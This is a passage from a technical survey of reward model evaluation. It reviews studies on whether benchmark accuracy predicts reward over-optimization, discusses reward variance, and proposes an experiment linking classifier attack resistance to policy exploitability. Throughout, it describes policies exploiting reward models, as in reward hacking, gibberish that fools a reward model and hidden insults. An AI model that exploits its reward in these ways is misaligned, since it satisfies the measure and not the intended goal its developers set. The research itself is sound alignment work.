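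Wen and colleagues tested the relationship with ten reward models built on Llama 3 8B, each trained with a different share of its labels reversed. Each model served in turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the share of the possible gold-score gain that a policy achieved when trained on the imperfect reward. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty, but models with similar accuracy still gave quite different results.

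The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so they are not independent. If the effective sample is ten, the 95% confidence interval for the PPO correlation runs from about 0 to 0.9. Reversing labels at random also produces errors unlike the systematic ones that policies usually exploit. For example, the translation reward in Pang and colleagues' study gave higher scores to translations with ellipses.

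Accuracy predicted the outcome of PPO better when the test paired very good responses with middling ones, probably because a policy in training soon stops writing bad ones. For best-of-$n$, accuracy on pairs of middling and poor responses was the better predictor.

### Tests that predict over-optimization

RewardBench's mathematics section pairs a correct human-written solution with an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. Human solutions are usually shorter, so a reward model can do well just by preferring short text. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) replaced this with RewardMATH, in which a reward model must score one correct machine-written solution above nine incorrect ones. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the performance of the optimized policies, while RewardBench scores hardly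 correlated with it at all. One small reward model near the top of RewardBench was among those whose gold scores collapsed fastest.

A follow-up measured over-optimization directly. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, had 14 reward models choose the best of up to 1,024 solutions. They then fitted one curve to the reward, $g(d)$, and another to the gold score, $f(d)$, and calculated

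$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $k$ is the largest distance tested. This resembles exploitability averaged over a range of distances. Measuring it took more than 500,000 evaluations per reward model, so the researchers looked for a cheaper test that would predict it. They tried 16. The table gives $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that each test explained, for five of them and two policies. The gold score here is whether the final answer is correct.

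| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | $r^2$, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | $r^2$, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4o in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine by various models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
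| Three by various models | Three by various models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

All 16 tests measure accuracy, but the one with three styles comes closest to testing resistance to edits. Its $r^2$ of 0.21 corresponds to a correlation of 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.8 for 14 models. The test in the last row has a correlation of 0.97, with an interval of about 0.91 to 0.99, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers tried many tests. Testing a reward model on different kinds of mistakes seems to matter more than testing it on different wordings of one mistake.

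The correlation is high partly because the test and the outcome are similar. To pass the test with nine incorrect solutions, a reward model must score the one correct solution highest. Choosing the best of 1,024 solutions similarly requires the model to give a correct solution the top score, and both used the same collection of problems.

The best predictors of $\gamma$ were not the best predictors of PPO results. One test with an $r^2$ of about 0.9 for $\gamma$ had an $r^2$ of 0.74 for PPO, while others exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues concluded that $\gamma$ is a useful check on a benchmark, but that designers should not try to maximize a benchmark's correlation with it. They also tested their approach on code and safety with nine reward models. It predicted best-of-16 results better than existing benchmarks did, but the safety results were unstable.

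### When the correlation disappears in training

The largest comparison, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), covers 113 reward models. It measured how often each model ranked the correct response first out of four, then used each model to choose the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests. The correlation between average ranking accuracy and average test score was 0.87. However, choosing from 16 responses moves the output distribution at most 1.8 nats from the base model, which leaves little opportunity to exploit the reward model.

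They also trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The untrained policy averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different model family or training prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

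Across all 17 models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.72. Without the worst model, which had learned from reversed preferences, it falls to 0.21. Among the nine models in the first row, it is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Accuracy was enough to tell broken reward models from working ones, but not to rank the working ones.

Malik and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reward models gave some of the worst policies because they came from a different model family than the policies did. They also found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on. A comparison that mixes model families could therefore mistake a family difference for an effect of robustness.

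These results measure how useful a reward was, not how far a policy exploited it. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from several training runs. This leaves out any later decline, which is where exploitation would show most clearly.

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* ranked DPO-trained policies by human preference, and it too measured how accuracy correlates with usefulness. Average accuracy across several kinds of task correlated well with the human rankings, and accuracy on mathematics was the best single predictor.

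### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A policy can also fail to improve because its outputs all receive similar rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied *reward variance*, the variance of the scores for a policy's own outputs. Unlike accuracy, which depends only on which of two texts scores higher, reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are.

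Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both are perfectly accurate on this pair, but the variances are 0.25 and 0.000025. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

For the second reward model, this minimum is about 22 times as long. They also proved that, for a simplified policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to raise the gold score than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model can succeed if it gives a high score to a good text that the policy already writes often.

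The variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so policies can learn at different speeds from the same reward. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

After a fixed number of training steps, a classifier with nearly flat scores may look hard to exploit because the policy has hardly changed. Hardening could have this effect if it pushes scores closer together, which might partly explain why Tamber and colleagues' policies had lower KL when trained against hardened models. Comparing policies at equal KL avoids mistaking slow training for robustness.

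### What is missing

None of these studies correlates resistance to search with exploitability. Wu and colleagues tested many reward models for resistance to edits, but compared the resulting text for only two of their own. Among the four verifiers that Huang and colleagues compared, the one the policy exploited was also the easiest to attack, but this would happen by chance one time in four. In tests by Tiwari and colleagues, a policy fully exploited a reward model that had resisted their attack. No later study from 2026 seems to have compared the two across enough models to estimate a correlation.

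Accuracy cannot stand in for resistance to search, since Zhang and colleagues' gibberish fooled the most accurate model on RewardBench 2.

### An experiment for sentiment and toxicity classifiers

Sentiment classifiers are a good place to measure the correlation because they are small, training a policy against one is cheap, and people can judge sentiment quickly. The experiment could run as follows:

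1. **Train many classifiers from one starting model**, such as DistilBERT. Vary the random seed, the amount of data, the share of wrong labels, and the type and strength of hardening. Leave out any classifier too inaccurate for practical use, because a few broken ones could create a correlation by themselves, as in RewardBench 2.
2. **Measure accuracy and held-out loss** on human reviews and on the base model's own text.
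3. **Attack every classifier** with the same reviews and the same budget, and report each family of attack separately. Record how far the score rises as well as whether the label changes. Include a search over complete texts, because edits alone would miss exploits such as very short outputs.
4. **Train the same policy against each classifier**, with the same openings, and compare the policies at fixed distances such as 10 and 20 nats.
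5. **Have people label the policies' texts** without knowing which classifier supplied the reward. They need an option for text with no clear sentiment, since a policy may write gibberish.
6. **Calculate exploitability** as the average probability of positive sentiment according to the classifier, minus the share of texts that people call positive. Then test whether attack scores predict it among classifiers with equal accuracy and held-out loss.

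With 100 texts per policy, the standard error of the human share would be at most five percentage points. With 50 classifiers, two distances and three raters per text, the raters would make 30,000 judgments in total.

The toxicity experiment needs two versions. A policy rewarded for low scores should be compared with attacks that hide insults, and a policy rewarded for high scores with attacks that make harmless text look toxic. Errors may also be rare. If 1% of a policy's texts contain a hidden insult, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. People should therefore label a larger share of the texts on which the classifiers disagree, and the researchers can correct for this oversampling when they calculate the average.

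### How many classifiers it would take

The standard calculation uses Fisher's transformation of the correlation coefficient $r$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(0.5)}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 29$$

classifiers. Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Other assumptions change the number considerably:

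| What the experiment has to detect | Classifiers needed |
|---|---|
| A correlation of 0.7 | About 13 |
| A correlation of 0.5 | About 29 |
| A correlation of 0.5 for any of five attack families, with a stricter 1% threshold for each | About 42 |
| A correlation of 0.3 | About 85 |

Controlling for accuracy could raise the number further. Suppose that a classifier's attack success rate and its error rate on ordinary text each have a correlation of 0.5 with exploitability, and a correlation of 0.6 with each other. Among classifiers with equal error rates, the correlation between attack success and exploitability is then only

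$$\frac{0.5 - 0.5\times 0.6}{\sqrt{(1-0.5^2)(1-0.6^2)}} \approx 0.29$$

and detecting it would take about 93 classifiers.

Chance differences between training runs also weaken the observed correlation. Suppose that 60% of the variation in exploitability measured from single runs reflects real differences between classifiers. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.39, and the experiment would need about 50 classifiers to detect it, with one policy run each. Averaging five runs per classifier would reduce this to about 33 classifiers, but would take 165 policy runs. Training more classifiers therefore takes less compute than repeating runs, unless training and attacking a classifier takes several times as much compute as a policy run.
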